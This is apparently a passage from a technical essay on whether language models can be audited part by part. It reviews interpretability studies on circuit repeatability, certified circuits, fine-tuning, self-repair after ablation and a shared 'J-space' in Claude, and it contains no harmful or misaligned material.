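The 2.5-point loss between domains, the figure that looks most like a measurement of leakage, is an average over 1,490 ordered pairs of tasks. If 1,400 of those pairs showed no loss and the other 90 lost 41 points each, the average would be about the same. An auditor needs to know the worst pairs, and the worst inputs within each pair. The researchers also included a task only if models answered both versions correctly on at least 60 percent of its problems, so the figure doesn't cover problems that a model finds hard. Nor does it cover behaviour that nobody turned into a task.

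Even as an average, 2.5 points is large for a safety argument. It means about one more wrong answer in every 40, while the earlier example of a 100-part audit allowed each part only one failure in 100,000 inputs.

The groups also cover only a small part of a model. Even if no two tasks shared a neuron, 46 groups of 0.1 percent would contain only 4.6 percent of its MLP neurons. Han and colleagues did not test whether the top neurons could do a task without the rest, and the smaller losses under mean and zero ablation suggest that these neurons are not the whole mechanism. An auditor could use larger groups, which may capture more of each ability but are less separate. In Qwen2.5-32B, going from 0.1 to 5 percent increased the loss in other domains from 2.0 to 16.6 points.

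Han and colleagues, like Goodfire, left out attention heads and scored neurons only at the last position of the prompt. If the same heads carry both social information and numbers to that position, they connect the social and formal domains in a way that a map of neurons does not show.

Finally, two groups may exchange a lot of information in normal use even if removing one causes only a small loss. Han and colleagues suggest that language neurons in the early layers parse the text and pass the result to neurons that reason about it. If so, the reasoning domains depend on language processing, yet removing the top neurons for a language task lowered scores in the other domains by only 0.5 points. One explanation is that these neurons mostly carry distinctions such as singular or plural, which rarely change the answer to a sum. The neurons that parse the question could be equally active on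 both prompts of a pair, and attribution patching would then miss them.

To test a group's causal isolation, an auditor would first have to know which signals the group receives. Han and colleagues propose future work on how the language system feeds the reasoning systems. They note that this should be easier to study in a language model than in a brain, because researchers can record every neuron and inspect every connection.

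## Whether a second analysis finds the same parts

An audit's conclusions should not depend on who carries it out. Two competent auditors who examine the same model should draw the boundaries between its parts in much the same places, or they cannot combine their work. If they divide the model differently, and one checks the arithmetic part while the other checks the language part, some components may belong to neither part and go unchecked. The boundaries should also stay valid after a model update, or at least be easy to redraw.

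Goodfire's communities depended on the clustering resolution, which gives some reason to doubt that a second analysis would find the same parts. The most thorough tests of repeatability concern circuits, which explain one task each, while a module may serve many. But researchers find circuits much as they find neuron groups, by scoring pieces of the model and keeping those above a cutoff, so neuron groups could have the same repeatability problems.

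### Thousands of defensible analyses of one task

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, analysed one behaviour of GPT-2 small in thousands of ways and counted how often the conclusions differed. The behaviour was the two-name task described earlier, in which the model should complete a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. Each analysis required seven choices: how to score connections, how to ablate them, where to get the corrupted prompts, which metric to judge the circuit by, what threshold to set for it, how to word the prompts and which prompts to sample. Every option came from published code, so a competent analyst could defend any of them. Mahale registered the plan and the decision rules before the main run.

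One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. In 8,279 of these, no circuit reached the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, but the median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.04. This is more overlap than chance would produce, since two random circuits of 200 edges would score about 0.003, but an auditor could hardly treat circuits that overlap so little as the same part.

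Mahale then asked whether the differences would matter in practice. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the general logic of how they work. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement a provider might file. Each statement described the behaviour as depending mainly on early, middle or late layers, and the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. The most common statement, produced by 41.1 percent of the analyses, was that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5 percent, was that it depends on a sparse circuit in the late layers.

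### The flip rate and filability

The flip rate is the probability that two analyses chosen at random lead to different statements. If $N$ analyses produce statement $c$ a total of $n_c$ times, it is

$$F = 1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Suppose ten auditors study a model, and six attribute a behaviour to early layers, three to late layers and one to middle layers. Then $F$, the fraction of pairs of auditors who disagree, is 1 − (30 + 6 + 0)/90, or 0.6.

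Mahale also proposes a rule for when such a statement is stable enough to file. At a tolerance of $\alpha$, a statement is "filable" if at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the defensible analyses produce it. With a tolerance of 20 percent, at least eight of the ten auditors would have to produce the same statement. If exactly eight did and the other two agreed with each other, 16 of the 45 pairs of auditors would still disagree.

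In the GPT-2 study, 73.2 percent of pairs led to different statements. The most common statement had a 41.1 percent share, well below the 80 percent needed at the loosest tolerance considered. A simpler statement, meant for a person affected by the system's decision, had only two possible versions but still differed in 39.5 percent of pairs.

The rule is practical because it does not require a regulator to decide which analysis is correct. But it also lets a statement pass when every method shares the same mistake, or when the statement is too vague to be wrong. The provider chooses which analyses to count, so someone has to check that the list is not too narrow. Mahale would require a citation for each analysis, which makes it harder to invent convenient ones but does not prevent the provider from leaving out inconvenient ones.

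### How much of the disagreement comes from circuit size

A standards body might hope to solve the problem by requiring every analysis to use the same value for one of the settings. The table gives the flip rate for pairs of analyses that share a setting.

| What the two analyses share | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| Metric for judging the circuit | 59.4% |
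| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with statements that mention only layers | 27.1% |

Using the same metric in both analyses improves agreement more than matching any other setting, but most pairs of analyses still disagree. The ablation method and the source of corrupted prompts together explain most of the variation in circuit size, yet matching either one barely changes the flip rate.

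Circuit size matters much more than any setting, but the analyst doesn't choose it directly, because it depends on which circuit reaches the threshold. Random circuits led to different statements in 42.3 percent of pairs. Discovered circuits of the same size were more consistent, so the analyses do contain information about the model.

The 27 percent figure understates the disagreement for small circuits. Every circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement, but so did every random circuit of those sizes, because a circuit that large touches almost every component. Without these 2,692 analyses, the flip rate for circuits of equal size rises to about 45 percent. An auditor who wants parts small enough to check separately would be working in the size range where the disagreement is greatest.

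This is a preprint by a single author about one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a repeat on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared. The flip rate could also change with a different mix of analyses. Almost every analysis that used comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit, produced a result, but 78 percent of those that used sufficiency, which measures what the circuit can do alone, found no acceptable circuit. As a result, just over half of the remaining analyses used comprehensiveness.

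### Different circuits that do the same job

Two circuits can look different and still do the same job, so a disagreement between two analyses might be harmless. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a copying task. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and should predict D. The rule doesn't depend on the words, so the researchers could vary how common the words were without changing the task.

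They used four bands of word frequency and a fifth condition that mixed them. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits. Their method, ACDC, goes through the model's connections and cuts each one whose removal changes the output by less than a set amount.

The circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. Those for rare words were usually larger, and circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them. But the edges found in only one band were unstable, with 87 to 93 percent of them appearing in just one of the three extractions.

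Makou and colleagues tested whether these edges did anything specific to their band by adding them to the edges that all five conditions shared. The gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on the band the edges came from. The researchers call this phantom specialisation, meaning structural differences between circuits that do not reflect different computations.

They also looked for a core of edges shared across the five conditions. Edges present in all five recovered only 14 to 71 percent of the circuits' accuracy, and the largest model had the lowest figure. Edges present in at least three recovered at least 99 percent in every model with more than 70 million parameters. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement, with another 75 circuits, found a similar core.

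To check that these tests can detect real specialisation, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue at the start of the prompt meant the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should use a memorised table. Ablation confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In all six, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the method can detect a difference, at least when it is this clear.

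The circuits were not fully interchangeable, however. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits extracted with rarer words were right 92.1 percent of the time on more common words, while circuits extracted with common words were right only 71.7 percent of the time on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. An auditor who used only common words could extract a circuit that leaves out connections the model needs for rare ones.

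The result also depends on testing individual connections. Many circuit studies keep every outgoing connection from any component that contributes at least one to the circuit. When Makou and colleagues tested the strict core this way, its accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. In an audit, the extra connections would be leakage, because they carry much of the information the described circuit needs without being part of it.

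### Why the two studies disagree

Mahale presents the GPT-2 results as evidence against the idea that such circuits are interchangeable. Two circuits agreed about 60 percent of the time on whether a given example was answered correctly, but this was almost exactly what chance would produce. Cohen's kappa measures the difference:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if the two circuits made their mistakes independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Mahale found a kappa of 0.015.

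Part of the explanation is that many of the GPT-2 circuits were poor. A third of them had only 10 of the model's 32,491 edges, and the smallest circuits were right on only about half the examples. Makou and colleagues started with circuits that worked, and in the four larger models every circuit kept at least 80 percent of the full model's accuracy. Two circuits that both do a task well are more likely to share a mechanism than two that barely do it.

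This can't be the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the large GPT-2 circuits, whose accuracy reached 95 percent. Two circuits that accurate agree on most examples whatever their mechanisms, so kappa mainly reflects whether their few mistakes coincide. Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 percent of examples in the four larger models, but they do not correct for chance. The circuits' average accuracy in those models ranged from 88 to 96 percent, so they would agree on about 79 to 92 percent of examples if their mistakes were independent. These circuits may therefore fail on different examples too. The transfer tests and the shared core are better evidence that they are equivalent.

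Makou and colleagues changed the words and repeated the extraction but mostly kept the method and its settings fixed, while Mahale changed the settings. When Makou and colleagues repeated the comparison with EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching, they again found that circuits had no consistent advantage on the band they came from. But the method affected how well the circuits worked. With the same number of edges as the ACDC circuits, the EAP-IG circuits kept only 2 to 15 percent of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models. They needed 2 to 5 times as many edges to reach half the full model's accuracy.

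Both papers could therefore be right about the circuits they studied. Repeated runs of one good method may find interchangeable circuits, while analysts who use different settings may find circuits that differ in both structure and function. To test this, someone could take circuits found with different settings, discard those that perform badly and run the transfer tests on the rest. Mahale did not look for a shared core or test how each circuit performs under the others' conditions.

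If circuits mostly differ in replaceable edges, an auditor should extract several and write the contract for the edges that most of them share. If the result instead depends on the settings, extracting more circuits with the same settings would only make one answer look more certain, so the auditor would also have to vary the settings and report how much the conclusion changes.

Even interchangeable circuits cause a problem for a compositional audit. If a model has several routes to the same result, checking one does not show whether the others are safe. Makou and colleagues' evidence shows that extraction is noisy and that different subgraphs can do the same job, but it does not show that the intact model uses several independent routes. They would have to ablate several circuits together to find out.

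### Variance and non-identifiability

More data could reduce some of this disagreement. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. They measured the exact effect of ablating each edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean effect. With a common gradient-based approximation, it was often larger than the mean.

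Averaging over prompts reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts still has a standard error of 10 percent of the mean. An edge whose true score is within a few percent of the cutoff could easily be included in one analysis and excluded from the next. A model with tens of thousands of edges may have many such edges.

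Méloux and colleagues then built 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and extracted a circuit from each. Across three tasks and three models, the average Jaccard index between these circuits was 0.561. At that level of overlap, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. When they reworded the prompts, the average index was 0.799, but that average leaves out one of the three tasks, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The two models with a billion parameters gave less stable results than GPT-2 small.

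Changing the settings made a larger difference. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, some circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.07 to 0.09 with the median circuit for the same task. The 0.07 is weak evidence about circuits good enough to use in an audit, even though it seems as bad as the GPT-2 result. It comes from a task where the circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on about 70 percent of prompts.

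Some disagreement would remain even with unlimited data, because several different circuits can satisfy the same criteria equally well. Such circuits are called non-identifiable. For example, any five of the six neurons that help Llama choose a word after "an" are enough, so an analyst looking for a sufficient group of five has six equally good answers. Makou and colleagues describe an earlier study that checked every possible explanation of some tiny networks trained on logical functions. It found many circuits with no errors, and the number of valid explanations grew quickly with the size of the network.

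Méloux and colleagues stress that unstable circuits do not prove non-identifiability, because noise and approximation errors also cause instability. An auditor can reduce noise with better estimates, but if several circuits are equally valid, the auditor has to describe all of them or adopt a rule for choosing one. Two auditors using the same rule would agree, but their choice would be no more correct.

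Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest, as a minimum, calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. To reach 0.8, two circuits of 100 edges each would need to share about 89. Their own results averaged 0.561, well below 0.8.

### How Certified Circuits works

One way to deal with unstable edges is to leave them out. The method that Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, propose does this and gives a mathematical guarantee for what remains. It can use any existing discovery algorithm:

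1. Make many random subsets of the example prompts, deleting each prompt with probability $p$.
2. Run the discovery algorithm on every subset.
3. Include an edge if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the resulting circuits, and exclude it if it is absent from more than a share $\tau$.
4. Abstain on every other edge, which also keeps it out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers any change to the dataset of up to $r$ edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt:

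$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor.$$

For one GPT-2 task, the researchers used $p=0.99$ and $\tau=0.9$, which gives $r=50$. To see why, suppose someone replaces 50 prompts. Each replaced prompt is missing from 99 percent of subsets, so about 60.5 percent of subsets (0.99⁵⁰) contain none of the 50. Only the circuits from the other 39.5 percent can change. An edge that appeared in more than 90 percent of circuits must therefore still appear in more than 50.5 percent, a majority.

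This argument supports slightly less than the paper's headline claim that the circuit stays unchanged. It shows that an included edge keeps its majority, but not that the edge would pass the 90 percent threshold again. A second auditor who ran the whole procedure on the edited dataset could abstain on that edge and get a smaller circuit. The guarantee also holds only with 99.9 percent confidence, because the method estimates the shares from 1,000 random subsets.

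On the two-name task in GPT-2 small, the ordinary method needed 30 percent of the model's edges to reach its best accuracy, and the certified version matched it with 12.9 percent. On a task about choosing a later year, the share fell from 4 to 1 percent. Certification also raised accuracy from 85 to 91 percent on a harder two-name task with new distractions in the prompts. Some of the unstable edges it removes seem to have been unnecessary or harmful. With 1,000 subsets, the method takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single run because it reuses most of the computation.

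For an audit, the guarantee's main weakness is that it assumes the discovery algorithm and its settings stay fixed. In Mahale's study, using the same sample of prompts reduced the flip rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. Certification covers changes to the prompts, so it would leave most of the flips in place. It doesn't cover changes to the model.

The guarantee may not even cover two auditors who use the same algorithm. The GPT-2 circuits came from 100 prompts per task, and the largest guarantee covered up to 59 edits to the dataset. If the second auditor wrote 100 new prompts, the datasets could differ by 100 edits. The larger guarantees also depend on deleting nearly all the prompts before each run. With 100 prompts and $p=0.99$, each run uses one prompt on average, so the vote tends to keep edges that matter on most individual prompts. It could exclude an edge that matters only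 in unusual cases, which may be the ones a safety auditor cares about.

Stability also doesn't show whether the algorithm is right. An algorithm that ignored the prompts and always returned the same edges would get a perfect certificate. Anani and colleagues warn against treating a certified circuit as a complete account of the model's behaviour.

### What fine-tuning does to circuits

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining, so an auditor needs to know which earlier checks still apply. Modules seem to settle early in pretraining, but they may not survive later training aimed at changing the model's behaviour.

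Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, studied fine-tuning on mathematical tasks that the models initially did badly. Earlier studies had mostly used tasks that a model could already do, and found that fine-tuning added a few components to existing circuits. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B on five tasks, including addition, sequences and least common multiples, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. They extracted a circuit containing 5 percent of the model's edges at each of several checkpoints.

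They measured how many nodes (components) and edges entered or left the circuit between checkpoints, as a share of the number in the original circuit. In the three tasks they highlight, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Most of the changed edges were in the middle layers, and the changes shrank as training went on.

The parts largely stay the same, but a compositional audit also depends on the edges, which are the interfaces between parts. If a component starts receiving information from different places, the assumptions behind its contract may no longer hold, so the auditor has to check it again even though it is still in the circuit.

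The method may also partly explain why the nodes appear stable. Pythia-1.4B has only 408 attention heads and MLP blocks, but a circuit with 5 percent of its edges has several thousand edges. Such a circuit probably includes most components both before and after training, which leaves little room for the set of nodes to change. The edges, by contrast, may appear less stable than they are. Makou and colleagues found that only 21 to 27 percent of edges recurred in all three extractions from the same version of Pythia-1.4B, though with a different method and new prompts each time. Some of the apparent changes between checkpoints could likewise come from edges close to the cutoff.

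Wang and colleagues also tested whether circuits for simple tasks could predict the circuit for a combined one. For problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, they took the union of two circuits, one for addition and subtraction and one for multiplication and division. They report that this union approximates the circuit for the two-step problem, and that using it to guide fine-tuning improved performance. This suggests that an auditor might predict which components a combined task will use. But a union lists only components and connections, so it does not show how the result of the subtraction reaches the multiplication, or whether the two circuits interfere when both are active.

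These experiments used arithmetic and narrow training, so they do not show whether a broad group, such as the social reasoning neurons that Han and colleagues found, keeps its boundaries when developers turn a base model into an assistant. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits in Llama-3.2-1B were about equally unstable before and after instruction tuning, but they compared circuits only within each version, not between the two. An auditor could check whether the same parts persist by comparing the overlap between versions with the overlap between repeated analyses of a single version. Only a drop below that baseline would be evidence that training had moved the boundaries.

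Redrawing the boundaries after each update may be practical for small models. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to extract their 75 copying circuits, roughly ten per circuit, and gradient-based methods are much faster. These figures don't include the time needed to write and check new contracts for the circuits.

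## Shared channels and compensation between parts

Even if auditors agreed on a part's boundary, checking that part alone would be worthwhile only if it were causally isolated. Isolation is difficult in transformers because all components write to one residual stream, so any later component can respond to what a part writes there. Other components also often compensate when researchers remove one, so the damage can be much smaller than the removed component's normal contribution. In the 46-task study, the model still solved most problems when average values replaced the top neurons for a task, which hints at such compensation.

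### Two parts that can replace each other

Suppose parts A and B both detect requests for dangerous instructions. When either part detects one, it adds 1 along a "refuse" direction in the residual stream, and the model refuses if the total is at least 1.

| Parts removed | Total along the direction | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Yes |
| A only | 1 | Yes |
| B only | 1 | Yes |
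| A and B | 0 | No |

An auditor who removes one part at a time will record that refusal does not depend on A and does not depend on B. Both entries are correct, but they do not show that refusal would survive the removal of both parts. A developer who assumed it would, and pruned or retrained both, would lose the refusals. If the direction triggered a harmful behaviour instead of refusal, the same tests would suggest that neither part causes it, and pruning A alone would leave the harm in place.

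The auditor can catch this case by silencing every part and restoring one at a time, since either part brings the refusals back. But that test fails in slightly more complicated cases. Suppose the model refuses only when A1 or A2 detects a dangerous topic and B1 or B2 detects a request for instructions. Removing any one of the four parts leaves the refusals intact, and restoring only one doesn't bring them back. The auditor has to test combinations of parts, as Goodfire did with the six neurons for the word after "an".

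B might also be a pure backup that writes 1 only when A has not. In the intact model, B writes nothing, so an auditor who watched it on a million ordinary inputs would describe it as inactive. That description becomes false as soon as someone changes A, so B's contract has to mention A's output.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model from Google DeepMind. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the change carry through the later layers.

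For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though removing a layer also deprives later layers of information. When McGrath and colleagues removed the attention heads in layer 18 on one prompt, those in layer 20 contributed more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads.

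They also found that late MLP blocks normally push down the logit of the model's top answer, and push less when an attention layer that supports the answer is removed. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two reactions together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. If a layer normally adds 2.0 to the logit, removing it would then lower the logit by only about 0.6.

Earlier researchers suspected that dropout causes such backups, since it trains a network to cope with missing units. McGrath and colleagues found them in this model, which was trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause.

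A removal test can be ambiguous when a later part responds to the part being removed. Let the output be $y=x+f$, where $x$ is the earlier part's contribution and $f$ is the later part's response. In the intact model, $x$ equals some input $u$. If the later part always cancels the earlier one ($f=-x$), the output stays at 0. If the later part is a backup that supplies $u$ only when $x$ is missing, the output stays at $u$. Removing $x$ doesn't change the output in either case, but the contracts would be very different. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor has to measure how the later part changes, as well as the output.

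### Compensation for single attention heads

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and used only factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models on general text. For their main experiment they used a million tokens from the data that developers had used to train Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as

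$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the model overcompensated, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit. An auditor could therefore learn little about a particular input from an average repair rate.

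Part of the repair came from layer normalisation, the rescaling step that this account has so far left out. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the stream by a scale $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

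Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. The 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half the loss, even though no other component has reacted. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat the figure as a rough indication. Anything that changes the stream's length changes how much all the other contributions count, so layer normalisation connects every part to every other part through a route that no list of messages between two modules would include.

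Another part of the repair came from erasure neurons, which partly cancel what an earlier component writes. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$ in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the most important neuron in the last MLP block made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases tested. But the neurons involved changed with the prompt. On the tokens where repair was greatest for one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors more than 16 percent of the time. An auditor therefore could not simply add a fixed handful of neurons to the head's interface.

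Rushing and Nanda argue that incomplete repair is less of a problem for circuit discovery, which only has to separate important components from unimportant ones. If a few components matter far more than the rest, they will stand out even when ablation understates their effect. A compositional audit requires more precise measurements because its contracts must limit how much each part does. If ablation measured an effect of 0.2 for a head that contributes 0.5, the resulting limit would be wrong.

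They also speculate that each layer may improve on the answer so far, with later heads doing a job only if earlier ones have left it undone. In the two-name task, some heads that researchers had labelled backups also copy names in ordinary text, and they start copying when they receive the stream that the main heads normally read. But heads that do very basic jobs, such as looking up the previous token, do not seem to have backups. If the explanation holds for even some heads, auditors would have to test those heads both when the earlier heads work and when they fail.

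### Whether the ablation itself creates the repair

An ablation can put a model into a state that no real input would produce, and Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be a by-product of this. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose a more specific explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that some later components were already pushing against the ablated one in the intact model, rather than switching on to replace it once it is missing. The ablation makes them push less, or even in the other direction, by an amount that depends on the value the experimenter substitutes.

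They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted, and asked whether each was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the preference for the correct answer. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. Instead of simply removing the core, they set its activation to a series of values and expressed each value $v$ as a dose:

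$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the neuron's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, a dose of 0 sets it to $m$, which removes the difference between the two statements, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the other statement.

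Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on the current statement and 2 on the other. Then $m$ is 4 and $\Delta$ is −4, so replacing the activation with zero is a dose of −2, which sends the opposite signal at twice the normal strength rather than just deleting the signal. If the activations were 5 and 4, the same zero would be a dose of −9. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 for a particular pair. With either method, the experimenter therefore applies a different dose to every prompt without choosing it.

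Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the correct answer at each dose. A direction here is a single neuron or a similarly small piece of a component. Between doses of −1 and 1, they modelled its contribution as a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda.$$

If "own" is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is −1, the direction contributes −0.5 in the intact model, 0.5 when the core's signal is gone and 1.5 when it is reversed. The contribution rises steadily as the signal falls, whereas a real switch would leave it flat until the signal fell below some level. Someone who saw only the ablation might think that a backup had switched on.

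The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. Of these, 52 were counterweights, with negative slopes, and 16 reinforced the core. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines using doses of 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. This supports a smooth response over an abrupt switch, though they acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit too. They also tested the two-name task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

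These results change the explanation of self-repair more than the basic finding that removing one component can greatly understate what it does. A counterweight is much the same as Rushing and Nanda's erasure neuron, which also weakens when the component it opposes is removed. The new claim is that this weakening explains compensation more generally, and that studies using different ablations measured different doses of the same effect. If so, McGrath and colleagues' 70 percent depends partly on the replacement values they used. Nobody has repeated their experiment with controlled doses, so it is too early to say how much of the Hydra effect this weakening explains.

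Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked. The earlier estimate of around 30 percent could still be right, because removing a whole head usually shortens the stream, while replacing a neuron's value with one from a matched statement doesn't necessarily do so.

The evidence comes from one true-or-false task, scored at a single token. The researchers chose the 81 directions because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the share of counterweights among them is weak evidence about the rest of the model. Thirteen of the directions and three of the GPT-2 heads did not pass their test, so other mechanisms could also be at work.

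If the law held more widely, it would help an auditor, because a contract can describe a fixed slope more easily than an unpredictable emergency response. The researchers could roughly predict which slopes would be large using only the model's weights, by comparing what the core writes with what each later direction reads. But the slopes also mean that the parts influence each other all the time, even when nobody intervenes. The auditor also cannot always add up the slopes for separate pairs. In models with two core neurons, small changes to both had a larger effect on the later directions than the sum of the separate effects.

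### A shared workspace in Claude

Parts of a model compensate for one another through the residual stream, so the effect on an audit depends partly on whether anyone can describe what the stream carries. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) identifies a small part of what it carries in Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The paper compares this part to the shared workspace in global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory in which many specialised brain processes work separately but can post information to a workspace that others read.

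To find the shared space, they measured how a small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer at the same position and later ones. They averaged this over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the matrix that turns the final stream into logits gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Strengthening the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later. At any moment, only about 25 of these directions are active above chance in the middle layers. The J-space consists of the states that combine a few of these directions, and it accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in the stream.

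The directions predict words by construction, but the model may also use them for reasoning that it never writes down. In one test, the prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping the "spider" and "ant" directions changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal was named in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

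Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the same information could influence the answer without passing through the J-space. They built a separate representation of each unspoken concept from the model's activity on other prompts and split it into a part inside the J-space and a larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part gave the intended answer in 61 percent of 90 prompts, compared with 28 percent for the outside part. When they swapped the outside part again while holding the concept's J-space values at their normal levels, the success rate fell to 6 percent, so most of the outside part's influence had apparently travelled through the J-space.

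Different processes can use the same direction. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" could change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 swaps made the intended answer the model's top answer, rising to 101 when the swap was applied at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers, perhaps because the model does not represent small numbers along these directions.

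Much of what the model does bypasses the shared J-space. After Claude read a Spanish passage, swapping Spanish for French in this space changed its answers when it was asked to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. Yet Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but barely affected several classification tasks.

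Anthropic did this research on its own models, whose weights are not public. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache describe several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers and report that the paper changed partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Neither fully replicates the causal tests.

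### A leak or an interface

Sharing a channel does not by itself rule out separate checks. The processor and other devices in a computer can share a bus, and programs share physical memory. Engineers can still reason about them separately because bus messages have a fixed format and memory protection limits where each program can write. If the brain has a global workspace, its specialised processes share a channel too. A defender of compositional audits could therefore argue that auditors can write contracts for a transformer's parts even though they all use the residual stream, provided that the contracts describe what each part reads from and writes to the stream.

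The J-space has some of the properties that part-by-part audits would require of a shared channel. Its directions are named, few are active at once, and an auditor can read them with one matrix multiplication per layer. This resembles the consistent message format predicted in the post on internal interfaces. A contract for a part that looks up capitals might require it to respond to the country named in the J-space and to nothing else in the residual stream.

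The test that held the J-space values fixed comes close to checking such a contract. It keeps the proposed interface constant, changes something outside it and looks for an effect, as the definition of causal isolation requires. On that reading, the 6 percent is a rough measure of leakage for two-step questions. It doesn't measure a module's leakage, because the experiment measured the model's final answer rather than one part's output, and changed only one concept's representation outside the J-space. For the Spanish passage, most of the information that matters for continuing the text travels outside the J-space, so a contract limited to the J-space would not cover it.

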